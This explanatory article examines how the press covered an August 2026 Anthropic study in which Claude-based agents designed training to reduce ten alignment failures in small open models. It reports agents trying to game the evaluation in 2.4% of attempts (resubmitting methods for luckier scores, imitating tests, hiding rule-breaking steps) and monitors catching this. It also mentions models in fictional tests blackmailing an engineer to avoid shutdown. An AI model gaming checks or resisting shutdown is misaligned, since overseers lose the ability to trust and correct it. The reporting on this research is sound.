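# How the press reported Anthropic's August 2026 study of AI agents that correct other AI models

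## What did the study do?

In August 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, published a study of AI agents that correct bad behaviour in other AI models. An agent is a language model with tools that let it search the web, write and run code, and work through many steps without a person prompting each one. The agents in the study ran on Claude. They devised training methods against ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and leaking private information, and the best methods reduced all ten on the study's own tests. Some outlets described the study as AI improving AI, or as a step toward AI that builds its own successors. Others reported that the agents had outperformed human researchers, and some led with the cheating found in 2.4% of the agents' attempts.

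### Authors and documents

Chen Yueh-Han, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner wrote the study. Chen was in the Anthropic Fellows Program, Kirchner works at Anthropic, and Wen's listed affiliation is the University of California, Berkeley. The Fellows Program funds engineers and researchers to work on a safety question for four months with mentors from the company. Anthropic says that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, that mentors pitch the project ideas, and that applicants need neither a doctorate nor machine learning experience. It also says that fellows mainly use outside infrastructure, such as open-source models, and aim to produce a public output, such as a paper. The study is therefore Anthropic research in its funding, its mentoring and part of its authorship, but most of it does not concern how Anthropic trains Claude.

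Three documents came out on 28 August 2026. The main one is a paper by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, with a long appendix on tests, rules and example proposals. Chen and colleagues also put nearly the same text on the Alignment Science Blog, which Anthropic describes as a place for research notes and early findings that its team does not think warrant a full publication. The third is a much shorter page that Anthropic wrote for the public. It opens with "As AI begins to build itself", whereas the paper's abstract opens with the difficulty of measuring whether automated research helps alignment.

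A preprint from the same month has a different title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which drops "Reliably" and adds "Well-characterized". In its abstract, the agents' methods work while "largely preserving" general capability, rather than "preserving" it as in the first version, and the human researchers' methods are now called "one-shot methods". All of these edits narrow the claims, so the preprint's wording is the better one to check headlines against.

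In an earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Claude agents work on the open problem of how to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, two human researchers recovered about 23% of the possible improvement in roughly a week and the agents recovered 97%, though the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Wen and Kirchner worked on both studies. The label "automated alignment researcher", or AAR, also dates from April, when Anthropic used it in the title of its public summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). "Research agent" is a plainer name for the same thing.

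### The basic terms

The research agents did post-training on small language models that other organisations had already built and released. In pretraining, a model learns language from an enormous body of text. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and "explicitly targets safety and helpfulness" (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026). Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers and users intend. An alignment failure is a measurable way in which it does not, such as deceiving them.

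A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or situations with a rule for scoring the responses. People use it to compare different models, or the same model before and after a change.

Recursive self-improvement is a much larger idea. Anthropic defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and says "We are not there yet." Axios, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who describes a future in which each version of Claude builds the next without human involvement. In his account, each new version is also more capable than the last, and so better able to build the next.

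Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions differ and no test settles whether a system qualifies. The term refers to the breadth of what a system can do, so a system could in principle be an AGI without ever building a successor.

### Ten failures and five small models

Chen and colleagues chose ten widely studied failures that a model in public use might plausibly show. For each failure, they picked one target model, whose behaviour the research agents try to correct.

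| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Target model |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth because the user believes something else | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that arrives in an adversarial disguise | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document or a tool's output | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully to gain an advantage it does not need | Llama-3.2-3B |
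| Deception | Under pressure, asserts what it elsewhere treats as false | Gemma-2-2B |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the supplied source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group steer what it writes | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information in the wrong setting | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Pursues a stand-in for the goal, such as a score, over what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B |
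| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently where it lacks the knowledge | Olmo-3-7B |

The five target models come from Alibaba (Qwen), Microsoft (Phi), Meta (Llama), Google (Gemma) and the Allen Institute for AI (Olmo). They have between 2 and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than leading commercial models. Anyone can download and retrain these five, and they are small enough to retrain in half an hour.

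Chen and colleagues used safety benchmark scores to choose a model for each failure. A model qualified only if it scored above 0.05 and below 0.9 out of 1 on every benchmark for that failure. The upper limit left room to improve, and the lower limit was there because a model that scores near zero may be unable to do the task at all. Each benchmark also needed at least 25 separately gradable items; the average was around 200. Among the models that qualified, Chen and colleagues took the one with the most room to improve. That is sensible for testing repairs, but it means that the agents worked on models with a known and sizeable fault.

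The study covers alignment problems that already have public benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues give practical reasons for choosing them over harder ones. The benchmarks make success measurable, at least by proxy, but progress is still slow because people have to propose, run and check each method. Chen and colleagues also consider this work comparatively safe to hand over to an automated researcher, because success is measured against a benchmark. Where fallible human judgment is the only check, the automated researcher's errors could go unnoticed.

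### One cycle, step by step

Each run deals with a single failure. First, four agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 search the web for earlier work and write what they find into a shared survey. One looks at general methods of safety training, another at methods for that particular failure, another at why the failure arises and how the usual measurements mislead, and the last at recent related work. Each entry in the survey describes a method and includes the settings needed to repeat it.

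Then five research agents, all built on Claude Opus 4.8, start work in parallel. Each gets a briefing that defines the failure, names the benchmarks that count, gives the target model's current score on each and lists the rules. The briefing on hallucination, for example, gives the target's score on one benchmark as 0.577 and hints that the model should answer using only what the passage states. It contains no test questions. Chen and colleagues justify naming the benchmarks by pointing out that human researchers also know which tests they are trying to improve on.

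Each agent reads the survey and the results so far, searches the web again, ranks a few candidate methods and picks one. Before any training, it describes the method in a short paper with a motivation, at least five references, the training objective, the data source and the settings. The system freezes this text before there are any results and later posts it unchanged beside the score, so an agent cannot invent a better reason for a method after seeing that it worked.

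An example from the appendix, on sycophancy, illustrates the scale of these methods. The target model answers an ordinary question, then receives a stock rebuttal such as "Are you sure?" The same model then writes two replies, one under an instruction to keep its position and one under an instruction to give way. Training uses direct preference optimization, a standard technique that works from pairs of better and worse answers, to make the first reply more likely relative to the second, with a frozen copy of the original model as the reference. This doesn't change the model's architecture or add to its knowledge.

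The monitor, another instance of Claude Opus 4.8, then reads the code. It approves a method only if no training data comes from the research agent or any other frontier model (one of the most capable models available), no larger model generates data, and no benchmark material enters the training in any form. These rules largely ban distillation, which means training a model to copy the behaviour of a stronger one. Without the ban, the research agent could have written thousands of well-behaved answers and trained the small model to imitate them, and the experiment would have shown little more than that Claude behaves better than a model with 2 billion parameters. In the sycophancy example, the target model wrote all of the answers itself.

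A second monitor compares the write-up with the code. It rejects the method if the two differ in any way that matters, or if the write-up leaves out anything a reader would need to reproduce the run. Approval covers only that exact code, so the method must be checked again after any edit.

The approved program then trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI computation. The agent submits the retrained model rather than a list of answers. A separate evaluator runs the benchmarks and returns only aggregate scores, so the agent doesn't see the test questions at this stage either.

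The score goes on a leaderboard, and the result goes to a forum with a copy of the code, where the other four agents can read it and build on it. The agent then opens a fresh session, with a memory file of what it has tried, and starts again. Sharing results seems to help. When Chen and colleagues re-ran the sycophancy search without the forum, the final result was about six points lower on a 100-point scale, and without the literature survey it was nearly nine points lower. Taking away internet access made no detectable difference. Each comparison rests on single runs, and Chen and colleagues call the finding only suggestive.

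Each run lasted up to 48 hours, or until scores stopped rising. In that time, the agents tried 44 methods against reward hacking and about 150 to 220 against each of the other failures.

### How the score works

The number that most coverage repeats is the share of the safety gap that a method closes, which the paper calls "headroom closed". For a single benchmark the formula is

safety gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

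The baseline is the target model's score before the research agents changed it. A result of 0 means no change from the baseline, 1 means a perfect score, and a negative number means the model got worse. Chen and colleagues call the starting model "untrained", which can mislead because its maker had already trained it to follow instructions. It lacks only the agents' additional training.

This figure is the share of the gap that a model closed, though readers can easily mistake it for a rate of good behaviour. A model that goes from 0.80 to 0.90 has closed half its gap to 1.0, and so has one that goes from 0.10 to 0.55, though the second still fails far more often.

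Each failure has three to five scored benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the scores. The geometric mean of n scores is the nth root of their product, so for three benchmarks it is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together.

| Benchmark | Baseline | Score after training | Safety gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.30 |
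| C | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.06 / 0.60 = 0.10 |

The product of 0.90, 0.30 and 0.10 is 0.027, and its cube root is 0.30, so the method closes 30% of the gap. An ordinary average would give 43%. If the model had stayed at 0.40 on benchmark C, the third value would be 0, and so would the product and the score, even with the same improvement on A and B. The ordinary average would still be 40%.

Chen and colleagues chose this rule so that an agent could not win by improving only on the easiest benchmark. They had some reason to worry, since in a separate check, a search against one benchmark alone did not produce a fix that carried over to other tests. But the rule is harsh, because a method that scored zero may still have helped on most of the benchmarks. This matters when comparing the agents' scores with those of human researchers.

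### The checks around the score

A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, so each method also had to pass a capability check. The evaluator tested the retrained model on 300 questions of general academic knowledge, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 prompts with precise instructions. It rejected a method if the model scored clearly below the original on any of these, which meant that the model's whole 95% confidence interval (the range that allows for chance in a small test) lay below the original's. With so few questions, the check catches only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. Chen and colleagues say in the appendix that the check rules out a collapse in ability but does not certify that ability is unchanged.

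To test whether a correction worked beyond the benchmarks the agents were optimising, the researchers held back one more benchmark for each failure. The agents never saw it, and the operating system blocked the research process from reading its files. It tested the same behaviour with different material. For prompt injection, the researchers switched to a setting where the model uses tools, and for privacy they used questions about the GDPR, a regulation the scored benchmarks had left out.

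They also used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI holds test conversations with another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the conversations, made up a new scenario for each, and scored the worst behaviour in each from 1 to 10, with lower numbers safer. Finally, they applied the methods to larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the original targets. For both the Petri and larger-model tests, they chose the method with the best held-out score from among the leaders on the leaderboard. The Petri results are cleaner evidence than the held-out scores, the other kind of unseen test, because nobody used the Petri results to choose a method.

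Two other parts of the study drew much of the attention. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 human safety researchers and scored them on the same benchmarks. They also asked a research agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat stronger model. In that test, the agent could create training data but not propose new training methods.

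## What did the outlets say?

The French technology site Clubic covered the study on 29 August 2026, a day after it came out, under the headline *Anthropic montre comment une IA peut désormais améliorer d'autres IA* ("Anthropic shows how an AI can now improve other AIs") (Loupia, 2026). Another French site, Begeek, followed on 30 August with *Anthropic confie la recherche sur l’IA à… une IA* (2026), in which Jordan Servan reports that Anthropic has handed AI research over to an AI. The New Stack, a news site for software developers, published Adrian Bridgwater's story on or shortly before 31 August. Four Signals' *Anthropic’s Claude fixed all 10 alignment failures* (2026) reproduces the story's headline in a digest of technology news. The headline credits Claude with all ten fixes and continues, "Then it tried to cheat 2.4% of the time."

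These three stories are a selection, so they can't show how common each claim was across all the coverage. TechCrunch, Unite.AI and the Chinese outlet 36Kr also covered the study, in articles not consulted here.

| Article | Main claim | Other claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clubic, 29 August (Loupia) | AI improves AI | Claude got better results than experienced researchers |
| Begeek, 30 August | A step toward AI that improves itself | An AI helps another AI to behave better; the system beats researchers on average and costs far less |
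| The New Stack, about 31 August (headline as in Four Signals) | The agents tried to cheat | Claude fixed all ten failures |

Begeek's article was the hardest to classify. The line under its headline is about speed and price, its first sentence is about one AI helping another, and, in a heading halfway down, the article gives recursive self-improvement as the real subject. The table classifies the article by that heading. None of the three headlines mentions AGI, and neither does the text of Begeek's article.

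### An AI that improves other AIs

Clubic's headline doesn't specify the kind of improvement, so a reader who saw only the headline could easily think it was about more capable models. Loupia is much more specific in the sentence below it, writing that Claude itself designs and tests methods for correcting alignment flaws in other models.

The article then introduces Chen Yueh-Han as the leader of the work, compares the system to a real laboratory and outlines one research cycle. The third paragraph mentions a monitoring agent. A short blurb in the page's metadata, apparently written for social media, also refers to supervision, describing Claude as working under surveillance and at low cost. It ends with the question of how far the approach would hold up in real conditions.

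Loupia describes Claude as doing the research and Anthropic as presenting it. Anthropic describes the work the same way. Its public page has a section headed "What Claude proposed", and the company wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 "quickly discovered a method" in the test on an unfinished Claude Opus 4.8.

Begeek, by contrast, never names Claude. It attributes the work to "the system" or the AAR, and a summary box at the top of the article credits Anthropic with creating an AI that can improve the alignment of other models. Someone who read only this article might well conclude that Anthropic had built a new AI for the purpose, but the research agents ran on existing Claude models.

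Begeek's article opens by saying that an AI is helping another AI to behave better, and that "on y est" (we're there). This is closer to the experiment than Clubic's headline because it specifies behaviour. The next paragraph reports that the system improved results every time without lowering the model's overall performance, and that the fix doesn't break the rest. The study's capability check was too coarse to support such an unqualified claim about performance.

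Begeek's article gets two smaller details wrong. It refers to ten benchmarks, but ten was the number of failures, and each had several benchmarks. It also says the system started each new round by gradually raising the level of the benchmark, but the benchmarks stayed fixed throughout.

### A step toward self-improvement

Under the heading "Le vrai sujet, c'est l'auto-amélioration récursive" ("The real subject is recursive self-improvement"), Begeek argued that if a model can improve its own alignment phase, it could go on to improve the way it is trained more broadly. If that loop really works, Begeek said, human AI researchers could lose part of their role much sooner than expected.

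Both steps are conditional, but the heading states no condition. The main experiment also did not test the first step's premise, because the agents in it retrained small models from other organisations. The closest test in the study had one Claude model work on an unfinished version of another. Anthropic says that the resulting method closed most of the safety gap between that version and the released Opus 4.8. This would have been the best available support for Begeek's argument, but the article leaves it out.

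The same article is more restrained elsewhere. According to its summary box, the work revives the prospect of an AI that helps improve itself, though it would still depend on good benchmarks. A later passage calls the result neither a total revolution nor a gimmick, and reports that the researchers think automated alignment training could soon become practical.

### Better than researchers, and cheaper

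In Clubic, Loupia writes directly under the headline, without qualification, that Claude's methods got better results than those of experienced human researchers.

Begeek compares the system with human researchers in several places, and its claims vary in strength. Under the headline, it says the system is faster and much cheaper than human researchers. In the summary box, it says the system "sometimes" outperforms them. Its most careful claim is in the body of the article, where it says the system's best method beats, on average, what experienced researchers propose "en moins de six heures" (in under six hours). The French doesn't make clear whether the six hours are the time the researchers had to come up with a proposal or the time the agents took to overtake them.

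The article adds that human-guided research directions did not improve performance. It does not say how many researchers took part or how many methods the agents tried, though both matter a good deal in a comparison with the system's *best* method.

Begeek also reports that Anthropic estimates the automated researcher costs about $4 an hour, compared with about $150 an hour for the company's human researchers. The $4 covers running the model through Anthropic's paid API for developers. Both figures are hourly rates, so they don't give the cost of finding a method that works.

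Begeek puts most of the limits in its last paragraph, after the self-improvement argument and the price comparison. It explains clearly that the system is useful only if the benchmarks reflect what developers want from alignment. Even then, people have to build, maintain and update those benchmarks, and the automated researchers also rely on an existing scientific literature.

The article includes no outside expert and quotes no one directly, not even the study's researchers. It does not mention the cheating, the monitors that looked for it, or the size of the models that the agents corrected. It also omits that the agents mostly settled on methods already favoured in the research literature and refined them. Anthropic reports this on its public page, and including it would have tempered the picture of an AI taking over research.

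Readers also can't easily check any of this from the article itself, because the links in its text all lead to other Begeek stories. The words "auteurs estiment que" (authors consider that) refer to the study's researchers, but they link to a story about Anthropic paying €1.3 billion after a dispute with other authors.

### The agents tried to cheat

Of the three headlines, only The New Stack's mentions cheating, and it puts the ten fixes first. It is fairly careful in saying that Claude "tried" to cheat. The word "Then" is less accurate, because it suggests that Claude finished the repairs before it tried to cheat. The cheating occurred in some of the attempts to find those repairs, and the researchers excluded the attempts in which they detected it. The phrase "of the time" is also loose, since the 2.4% is a share of attempts.

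Four Signals, which Gene Conroy-Jones runs for engineering leaders, published the headline with its own summary. It reported that Claude fixed all ten categories of failure without degrading general capabilities, on benchmarks that included ConfAIde and PrivaCI-Bench, two tests of how models handle private information. It also reported that Claude tried to cheat in 2.4% of cases by extracting test labels (the correct answers) and cherry-picking results. That description of the cheating matches the study's own account roughly at best. In the study, most of the cheating consisted of resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, building training data to imitate the test, or hiding a step that broke the rules.

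Four Signals advises readers who deploy autonomous agents on safety work to set up other agents to detect and constrain cheating. An AI persona scores the digest's stories for relevance and gave the one about this study 9 for novelty and 5 for "actionability".

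## Did the agents fix the ten failures?

Four Signals reproduced a headline saying that Claude "fixed" all ten failures. The two French articles make weaker claims with the verb *corriger* ("to correct"). Loupia describes methods meant to correct flaws, and Begeek describes a system that can correct flaws "sur 10 tests" (on 10 tests). The headline's wording may well come from Anthropic's public page, which says that Claude "found fixes that improved the target benchmarks without degrading capabilities". That sentence is about higher scores, but a model can score higher and still misbehave often. In the paper, Chen and colleagues prefer "mitigate", which fits their results better.

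### How far each failure shrank

For each failure, the table shows what share of the safety gap the best accepted method closed on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve.

| Alignment failure | Safety gap closed | Gap remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | 4% |
| Deception | 82% | 18% |
| Prompt injection | 79% | 21% |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 33% |
| Social bias | 60% | 40% |
| Privacy violation | 57% | 43% |
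| Power seeking | 41% | 59% |
| Hallucination | 40% | 60% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | 61% |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 74% |

Even on the study's own tests, "fixed" is close to accurate only for reward hacking. For power seeking, hallucination, concealing uncertainty and sycophancy, more than half of the gap to a perfect score remained when the search ended. A model could become much safer without reaching a perfect score, but the remaining gaps are large enough for users to notice. On one hallucination benchmark, the target model started at 0.577, so about 42 answers in 100 failed. Closing 40% of that gap would raise the score to about 0.75, and about a quarter of the answers would still fail.

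The 26% for sycophancy is the geometric mean of uneven results on three benchmarks. The winning method closed about 68% of the gap on a benchmark of feedback on users' work, and 33% on one made from posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. Given the overall score, it can have closed only about 8% on the third, which tests whether a user's stated opinion changes the model's answers to questions. That test is very close to how the study defines sycophancy.

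These percentages are also inexact because each is the best of many noisy measurements, which luck usually inflates somewhat. Chen and colleagues point out this bias when they compare the agents with people, but it applies to the table as well. The deception result is at least repeatable, since Anthropic reports an average of 85% over several runs. For sycophancy, final scores varied more between repeats of the same set-up than between different set-ups, some of which differed by six to nine points. The order of 39%, 40% and 41% is not meaningful. Each failure also had its own benchmarks and target model, so the table can't show that reward hacking is easier to correct than sycophancy.

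In the main experiment, each method corrected one failure in one model, not all ten in the same model as a reader of the headline might assume. The score did not change if another failure got worse. To look for such side effects, Chen and colleagues ran two more searches on larger models, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 72 billion. In each search, twelve agents spent a week trying to improve ten kinds of behaviour in the same model, and Petri scored all ten together. This list differed from the main ten in that it included self-harm and child safety, for example, and left out prompt injection and power seeking.

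Both models improved in all ten areas, and the researchers rarely found that improving one area significantly worsened another. This is good evidence that the corrections can coexist. But the gains were smaller than most of those in the main experiment. The best accepted method closed about 22% of the gap in the 32-billion-parameter model and 39% in the 72-billion-parameter one.

### Did the improvement carry over to other tests?

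Training can raise a model's score by fitting the model to the quirks of a benchmark. The held-out benchmarks are a check on this, and the top method for each failure beat the original model on all ten. Chen and colleagues did not use the held-out scores to pick the top methods, so the result can't come from choosing methods that happened to score well on those benchmarks.

They then ran the training recipes again on larger models, and the gains remained. In four cases the larger model came from a different developer, which is a harder test than changing only the size. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards.

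| Alignment failure | What the held-out benchmark used | Larger model, and its size relative to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Text-adventure games that reward unethical choices | Qwen3.5-4B, 2 times |
| Deception | New situations with an incentive to deceive | Gemma-2-9B, 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection | Attacks on a model that uses tools | Qwen3.5-4B, 2 times |
| Jailbreaks | An unseen family of disguises for harmful requests | Olmo-3-7B, 1.8 times |
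| Social bias | Scenes with two people and new occupations | Phi-4 14B, 2 times |
| Privacy violation | Questions about the GDPR | Phi-4 14B, 3.7 times |
| Power seeking | Unseen text-adventure games | Phi-4 14B, 4.7 times |
| Hallucination | Checking summaries against their sources | Llama-3.1-8B, 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | Science questions | Phi-4 14B, 2 times |
| Sycophancy | False premises, with pushback over several turns | Qwen3.5-4B, 2 times |

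In Petri's test conversations, the retrained models behaved more safely than the originals for almost every failure and at almost every conversation length (one, three or five turns). The results were similar for the larger models. Together, these tests make it very unlikely that the agents merely inflated the scores they could see.

The size of the improvement is much less certain. Chen and colleagues give exact Petri scores for only two failures, based on three-turn conversations. On prompt injection, the average fell from 8.7 to 2.1, where 1 is the safest possible score. That is about 86% of the possible improvement, close to the 79% on the benchmarks. On deception, the failure Anthropic used to illustrate the study, the average fell from 7.5 to 5.7. That is only about 28% of the possible improvement, compared with 82% on the benchmarks. Petri scores each conversation by its worst behaviour,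 so it is a harsh measure. Even so, a model that averages 5.7 is still far from free of deception.

A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard scored 5.4 in Petri, so it did at least as well there as the winner. On prompt injection, the middle method improved the score by 6.2 points, compared with the winner's 6.6. Chen and colleagues treat this as an open question because they tested only four methods for each of the two failures. One possibility they suggest is that once a method satisfies a set of benchmarks, higher scores on them may no longer correspond to better behaviour elsewhere.

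A side experiment also suggests that benchmark scores are a rough guide. In it, the agents could use only training methods that another Claude model had judged surprising. For sycophancy, the best such method closed 34% of the gap on the benchmarks, compared with 23% without the restriction, but it did worse in Petri, where it barely improved on the original model. For power seeking, both approaches closed 41% of the gap on the benchmarks, but the model trained with the surprising method was far safer in Petri.

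Using several benchmarks at once seems to matter a great deal. When a team of agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, that method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other. The researchers repeated the test on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each optimising for a different benchmark. Every team raised its score on its own benchmark, but on the other tests the average change from its winning method was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1.

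In the prompt-injection test, the same method closed 69% of the gap on InjecAgent, the main experiment's held-out benchmark for prompt injection, but failed on two other tests of the same behaviour. The InjecAgent result appears in a chart but not in the text that discusses the test. It doesn't overturn the main result for prompt injection, because the winning method there also improved on the other benchmarks. But success on one held-out benchmark is weaker evidence than it seems.

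The held-out benchmarks were also closely related to the scored ones, because Chen and colleagues required each to test the same underlying mechanism with new material. They consider lying under pressure and lying on instruction to be different problems, and a fix for one may not help with the other. The deception result is about lying under pressure, so "fixed deception" would be too broad even if the score had been 100%.

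Anthropic has faced the same difficulty with its own models. Its researchers found that, in fictional dilemmas, AI models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. After Claude 4, Anthropic knew that its safety training had to improve, but it was not sure at first which changes would work beyond the scenarios where it had caught the harmful behavior.

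### Did the models lose other abilities?

Anthropic's phrase "without degrading capabilities" is too strong. According to the paper's appendix, scores for following instructions fell in all ten retrained models. They fell by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in the models retrained to fix prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy violation and hallucination. The test has 200 prompts, and a response passes only if it follows every instruction in its prompt. A drop of 10 points therefore means that a model passes on 20 fewer prompts.

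The other two abilities held up better. General knowledge scores stayed level or rose in eight of the ten models, and school mathematics scores did so in seven. But the mathematics score fell by 5 points in the model retrained against social bias. The largest reported drop in mathematics, 10 points, was in the model retrained against reward hacking, the failure that came closest to a complete fix.

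All of these models passed the capability check, which misses drops smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points. That threshold follows from the size of the test. Suppose that a model passes 150 of 200 prompts, a score of 75%. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) ≈ 0.06

or about 6 points either way. The check rejects a method only when the two models' intervals don't overlap, so with a margin of 6 points on each side, the scores have to be about 12 points apart.

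Chen and colleagues note that every one of the drops in instruction-following was small enough for the intervals to overlap. But two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is statistically significant. The usual test combines the two margins as √(6² + 6²), which is about 8.5 points. By that standard, the five largest drops would probably all count as real losses. The direction is also hard to put down to luck. If the training had no effect on this ability, some scores should have risen, and none did. (The ten results aren't fully independent, since some of the models started from the same original.)

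Instruction-following plausibly suffered most because a model trained to ignore manipulative text in a prompt may learn to ignore any added text, including a harmless request for a certain format. The research agent warned of this in its write-up of the winning method for deception and added training examples to prevent it, but the deception model still had one of the five largest drops. Across the whole study, 63% of methods included some safeguard for general ability.

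The way the search works may have made the losses worse. An agent gains nothing by keeping a model's abilities well above the limit, so it can trade them for a higher safety score until the check stops it. The same thing happened in the week-long searches on larger models, but with refusals instead of instruction-following. In those searches, the researchers rejected any method that made the model refuse harmless requests measurably more often. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring method closed 48% of the safety gap but failed this test, and the best accepted method closed 22% and barely passed. Of the 73 methods rejected in that search, 69 had made the model refuse too much.

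A pass therefore rules out only a collapse in the three tested abilities. A retrained model could have become worse at writing code, for example, and still passed. More questions would detect smaller losses, but the researchers kept the tests short because they had to repeat them for every method.

On its public page, Anthropic warns that accepted methods may have harmed abilities that nobody measured, but does not mention the losses in instruction-following that the researchers found. A journalist who read only that page would have had no reason to doubt the phrase "without degrading capabilities".

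### Limits that the researchers acknowledge

The agents improved models by raising a score, so they could work only on failures that somebody already knew how to measure. Anthropic describes the ten failures as narrow compared with the problems of models in public use, and gives political bias as an example of what the study left out. Some failures are so rare or so new that no benchmark exists for them. Chen and colleagues add that a failure may look too minor in today's models to justify a test and still become dangerous in more capable ones.

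The researchers did not observe any of the retrained models with real users. Where a benchmark exists, it is a proxy for how a model behaves with them. Petri is also a proxy, although its conversations are more varied.

Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the corrections would survive a large amount of later training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks such as programming. Developers often train models further in this way, and doing so could weaken an earlier correction.

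The April study by Wen and colleagues is a reason to take this gap seriously, although it involved a different task. When Anthropic applied the agents' winning method to its own production model, the improvement was not statistically significant, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*.

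## Was this AI improving AI, and what did people still do?

The claim that an AI improved other AIs can mean at least three things. One AI may design another's training. It may teach the other by writing answers for it to copy. Or it may make the other more capable, able to do things it could not do before. Clubic's headline fits all three. TechCrunch's *An Anthropic researcher just gave us a peek at self-improving AI* (2026) opens with the goal of training AI models with other AI models, which could mean designing or teaching. The study supports the claim about design. The rules forbade teaching, and nobody tried to make a model more capable.

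### Designing the training

For each method, a research agent chose the training objective and data, and wrote the code. The retrained models behaved better on unseen tests, so in this sense the headline is accurate.

A side experiment on sycophancy suggests that the agents' choice of objective mattered a lot. Chen and colleagues re-ran the search with limits on what the agents could change. When the agents could use only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, their best method closed 4.5% of the safety gap, even though they could build any data the normal rules allowed. With unaltered public data, the figure was 6.0%. The researchers then also allowed self-distillation, in which a copy of the target model serves as its own teacher, and the best result rose to 18.7%. Without these limits, it was 26.4%.

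Each figure comes from one run on one failure, so the difference between 4.5% and 6.0% may be chance. Chance is less likely to explain the jump to 18.7%. Much of the remaining difference seems to come from activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it generates text. The winning method steered a copy of the target model away from agreeing with the user, then trained the target model to match the steered copy's predictions.

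### Teaching by example

In that method, the small model was its own teacher. This was typical of the study, because the ban on distillation kept Claude from passing on its own good behaviour. About 74% of the 1,601 proposed methods trained on text that the target model had written. Methods also used public datasets and labels computed by fixed rules.

The agents wrote templates, such as stock phrases that put pressure on a model, and 94% of methods used templated or program-generated data. In the winning method for deception, little of the training text came from Claude. The program first collected Gemma-2-2B's answers to plain factual questions. It then repeated the questions with some form of pressure added and trained the model to give its original answer anyway. In an example from the agent's write-up, a user offers a $200 tip to hear what they want to hear.

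The agent's program also planted false statements, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and trained Gemma, the small model, to correct them. The program supplied a fixed opening of three to five words for the desired answer, and Gemma supplied the rest, including the correct fact. Gemma could already name Canberra as the capital, and the training taught it to keep giving that answer despite the false statement.

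AI models also graded some of the benchmarks and all of the Petri conversations. The agents saw these grades only as scores, and the target models did not train on them.

### Making a model more capable

An agent gained nothing by making a target model better at mathematics or general knowledge, because the capability check could only disqualify a method. The retrained models mostly kept their scores in those two areas but scored lower on following instructions, so the results give little support for reading "improve" as "make smarter". The word is still fair in another sense, because a model that lies less is better.

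### What people did

Anthropic writes that Claude trained the models "autonomously". That fairly describes the search for methods, but people had made many of the important decisions before it started.

| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the ten failures and the target models | People |
| Selecting and checking the benchmarks | People |
| Setting the rules, time limit and computing budget | People |
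| Surveying earlier research | Four Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents |
| Choosing, describing and coding a method | Research agents |
| Checking the code against the rules | Monitor |
| Deciding what to try next | Research agents |
| Deciding how to select methods for further tests | People |
| Holding and scoring the Petri conversations | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

Checking the benchmarks took a good deal of manual work. For each candidate, the researchers read roughly 25 test examples and 25 responses from models, and they accepted it only if it met four criteria, which *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* sets out in an appendix:

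- The answers marked as correct had to be correct.
- The benchmark had to differ from the others for the same failure in its subject, its scoring, its format or the way its makers had produced the data.
- The responses had to show the failure itself, and not a model that had misunderstood the test.
- The whole test had to run in about 30 minutes.

The study used more than 25 public benchmarks, so the researchers must have read well over a thousand examples and responses. The third criterion probably needed the most judgement. A model with 2 billion parameters can give a false answer by mistake, and if a benchmark had counted this as deception, the agents would have worked on the wrong problem.

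When a benchmark took too long to run, the researchers used a representative sample of it. If a specialised grading model caused the delay, they could replace it with a stronger general model after checking that the new model reproduced the original grades.

People also decided how the agents worked. In the April study, Wen and colleagues found that agents did worse when they had to follow a prescribed sequence of steps. In the August study, Chen and colleagues still prescribed a sequence, which required a write-up and an approval before every training run. They explain that the agents produced far more methods than a person could check by rerunning them, so people needed to be able to read what each method did.

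Agents rarely proposed reinforcement learning, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the limit of about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. With a week of training per method, the agents might have preferred different techniques.

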